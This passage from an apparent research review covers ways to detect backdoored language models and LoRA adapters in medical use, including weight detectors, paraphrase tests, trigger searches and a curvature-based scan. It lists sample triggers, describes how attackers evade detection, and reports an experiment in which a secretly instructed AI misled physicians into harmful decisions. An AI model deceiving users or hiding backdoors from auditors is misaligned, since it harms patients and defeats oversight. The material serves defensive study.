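Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used a larger reference set. For each of three model families, they trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, using 20 measurements of one layer's attention weights. Each detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters in its test, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

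However, the new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:", so the test does not show whether the detector would recognise a different attack. The team also assumes that the attacker does not know about the detector or try to avoid it.

The two studies also differ on which measurements reveal tampering. Lelle found that the size of the weight changes was informative but their concentration in a few directions was not. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with size measures alone reaching an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.65. The studies examined different models and different parts of the network, so a hospital should not expect a published cut-off to work for its own adapter.

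The reference in *LoRA-Patch* is instead the trusted base model, which is usually available when the suspicious part is an adapter. The test compares the "refusal direction", the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests, with and without the adapter. In Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction more than a single clean adapter did. A medical backdoor that changes a drug recommendation but not refusals might not produce such a shift.

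### Rewording the question

Yang and colleagues ran another test that a hospital can repeat without access to the model's weights. They had GPT-4o reword the input prompts, then measured how often the attack still worked. Average attack success across the tasks fell by 42.65 percentage points in the fine-tuned GPT-4o and by 16.87 points in Llama-3.3 70B.

Wording matters even though these attacks have no secret trigger, probably because every training example for a task used the same question, with only the patient's details changing. The models may have learned to link the harmful answers partly to that exact question, making it work somewhat like a trigger. Staff who phrase their questions differently might therefore see harmful answers less often than in the original tests.

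To use this as a check, a hospital could give the model the same case in several wordings and look for contradictory advice. But clean models also change their answers when a question is reworded, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often this would cause a false alarm.

An attacker can also prepare for the test by including reworded questions in the poisoned training data. When the team did this, rewording the test questions lowered attack success by only 10.46 points in GPT-4o and raised it by 1.08 points in Llama-3.3. Adding reworded questions takes the attacker little effort, so consistent answers are weak evidence that a model is sound. Rewording would probably not affect a backdoor triggered by a drug name either, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the name.

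### ToxScreen: searching for an unknown trigger

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these experiments, tests whether an auditor can find a trigger without seeing the training data. The team made roughly 800 backdoored versions of six general-purpose models with 1 to 70 billion weights. It also trained a clean control for every set-up, using the same data without the poisoned examples. Most models had a poisoning rate of 10%, and the rest had 1% or 5%.

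The backdoors had four aims: obeying harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and criticising one public figure. The team used five kinds of trigger:

- the single token "pls"
- the phrase "the year is 2027", with "the year is 2026" in the matching clean examples
- descriptions of Joe Biden, such as "President Biden", with the name "Joe Biden" held back for testing
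- a writing style full of youth slang
- any discussion of the targeted public figure, without an added word or phrase

The last kind is the closest to poisoning a model's advice about one drug, because the subject itself activates the behaviour.

Not every backdoor worked. The strongest attack on message labelling succeeded 100% of the time in the three smallest models but only 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. The attack on refusals, however, was most effective in Llama-3.1-8B, where it succeeded 82% of the time. A search can't be expected to find a trigger that has little effect, so Hughes and colleagues judge the methods mainly on the backdoors that worked.

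The auditor in these tests has the model's weights and knows what harmful behaviour to look for, but does not know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain that the auditor must know the attacker's aim because a search without a definition of harm would also find the many harmless behaviours in an ordinary model that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make an ordinary model answer in Spanish.

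#### Trying one token at a time

The simplest method adds a candidate token to about 150 test prompts and records how often the harmful behaviour appears. One team repeated this with about 24,000 random tokens, then ranked the tokens by how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This is a best case, because the team added the real trigger to the list and placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular token about 19% of the time. An auditor could try all 128,000, which would take around 19 million model answers. But there are more than 16 billion pairs of tokens, so trying every phrase soon becomes impractical.

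Ranking first is not always informative either. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful messages as safe. In another version, which had a backdoor to stop the model from refusing requests, the real trigger ranked 345th. The other high-ranking tokens were jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training without anyone having planted them.

A medical auditor could shorten the search by testing drug names, note headings and common abbreviations instead of random tokens. Testing 2,000 names with 50 questions each would produce 100,000 answers, which is manageable. Scoring the answers would be harder because the correct advice also depends on the drug.

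#### Searching with gradients and curvature

The team also tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses the model's gradients to build, step by step, a short string of tokens that makes harmful compliance more likely. This method and a version also designed to suppress the refusal direction both found ordinary jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

Another method looks for inputs that bypass the weights normally responsible for a behaviour. It starts with a number *B*, which measures how strongly the model's internal activity points in a chosen direction, such as refusal. It then examines how a change in the input *x* alters the effect of the weights *θ* on *B*:

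*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ* ∂*x*

The largest singular value of *M*, written *σ*₁, is the greatest effect that an input change of a fixed size can have. For each candidate *c*, the method compares *σ*₁ with and without the candidate in the prompt:

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(with *c*) / *σ*₁(without *c*)

If *σ*₁ is 10 for a plain request and 2 with the candidate added, the ratio is 0.2, so the candidate has largely disconnected refusal from its usual weights. Most ordinary jailbreaks did not lower the ratio this much. The team kept only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80. This removed most of the false positives and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

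In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan based on this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The scan still needs the trigger, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. The cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's methods and 0.80 in its results. If the team adjusted the cut-off after seeing the data, the method may do worse on new models.

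The Biden backdoors suggest that a tester does not always have to guess the exact trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, although neither was a planted trigger. A backdoor linked to one blood thinner might also respond to the names of other blood thinners, which would make it easier to find.

Lelle found a narrower spread. A backdoor trained on one reference to an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", activated on 96% of test inputs with other RFC references but on only 17% of those with similar references to other standards bodies. Lelle's behavioural test, which tries a fixed set of phrases, separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones when the set included RFC references. Without those references, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters. For a different trigger made of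 common English words, one of the test's two measures failed completely when none of the phrases resembled the trigger.

#### Side effects on other tests

Some backdoored models behaved differently from clean ones even without the trigger. Their average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean controls, but scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10 points. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Backdoors that suppressed refusals tended to lower the score, and those that made the model more negative tended to raise it.

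Many of the models were also unusually easy to jailbreak. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens produced a jailbreak success rate of 53% or more. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger. This warning helps a hospital make the right decision, which is not to use the model. But it does not prove tampering, because poor safety training can also make a model easy to jailbreak.

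Attackers can try to prevent these side effects. In a further experiment, the team trained models to learn the backdoor while matching the original model's internal activity on clean inputs. Backdoors against refusals then worked only about 9% of the time. Backdoors that changed the tone still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding the Llama-3.1-8B models, which the training had badly damaged.

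None of the models or attacks was medical. Hughes and colleagues call their own backdoors unrealistic in many ways, but reason that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. Using the methods in medicine would also require a precise target. An auditor can test whether a model approves ibuprofen with warfarin, but a general search for dangerous medical advice covers thousands of drug pairs, doses and diagnoses. The curvature method also needs an internal direction that represents the behaviour. The team used directions for refusal and sentiment, and there may be no equivalent for a false dose.

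### The clinician as the last check

If these tests miss the tampering, the remaining safeguard is the clinician who reads the answer. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, the October 2026 physician experiment mentioned earlier, secretly instructing the AI to mislead raised the share of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%. Only two of the 225 physicians reported suspecting manipulation.

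The share of correct choices fell from 83% to 25%, even though all the participants knew the field of the test cases, and more experienced physicians did not clearly do better. The comparison condition used the same model with instructions to steer physicians towards correct options. With that version, 21 physicians made a harmful decision, compared with 190 with the misleading one.

The 49% figure is not an estimate of the harm from a poisoned model, because the misleading behaviour came from a prompt. A prompted model can keep misleading a physician throughout a conversation, including when it answers the physician's doubts. A model that has learned a false fact might drop the claim when challenged, or contradict itself. However, the misleading model repeatedly recommended a harmful choice, so physicians had many more chances to notice a pattern than they would with a backdoor that activates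 for one patient in a thousand.
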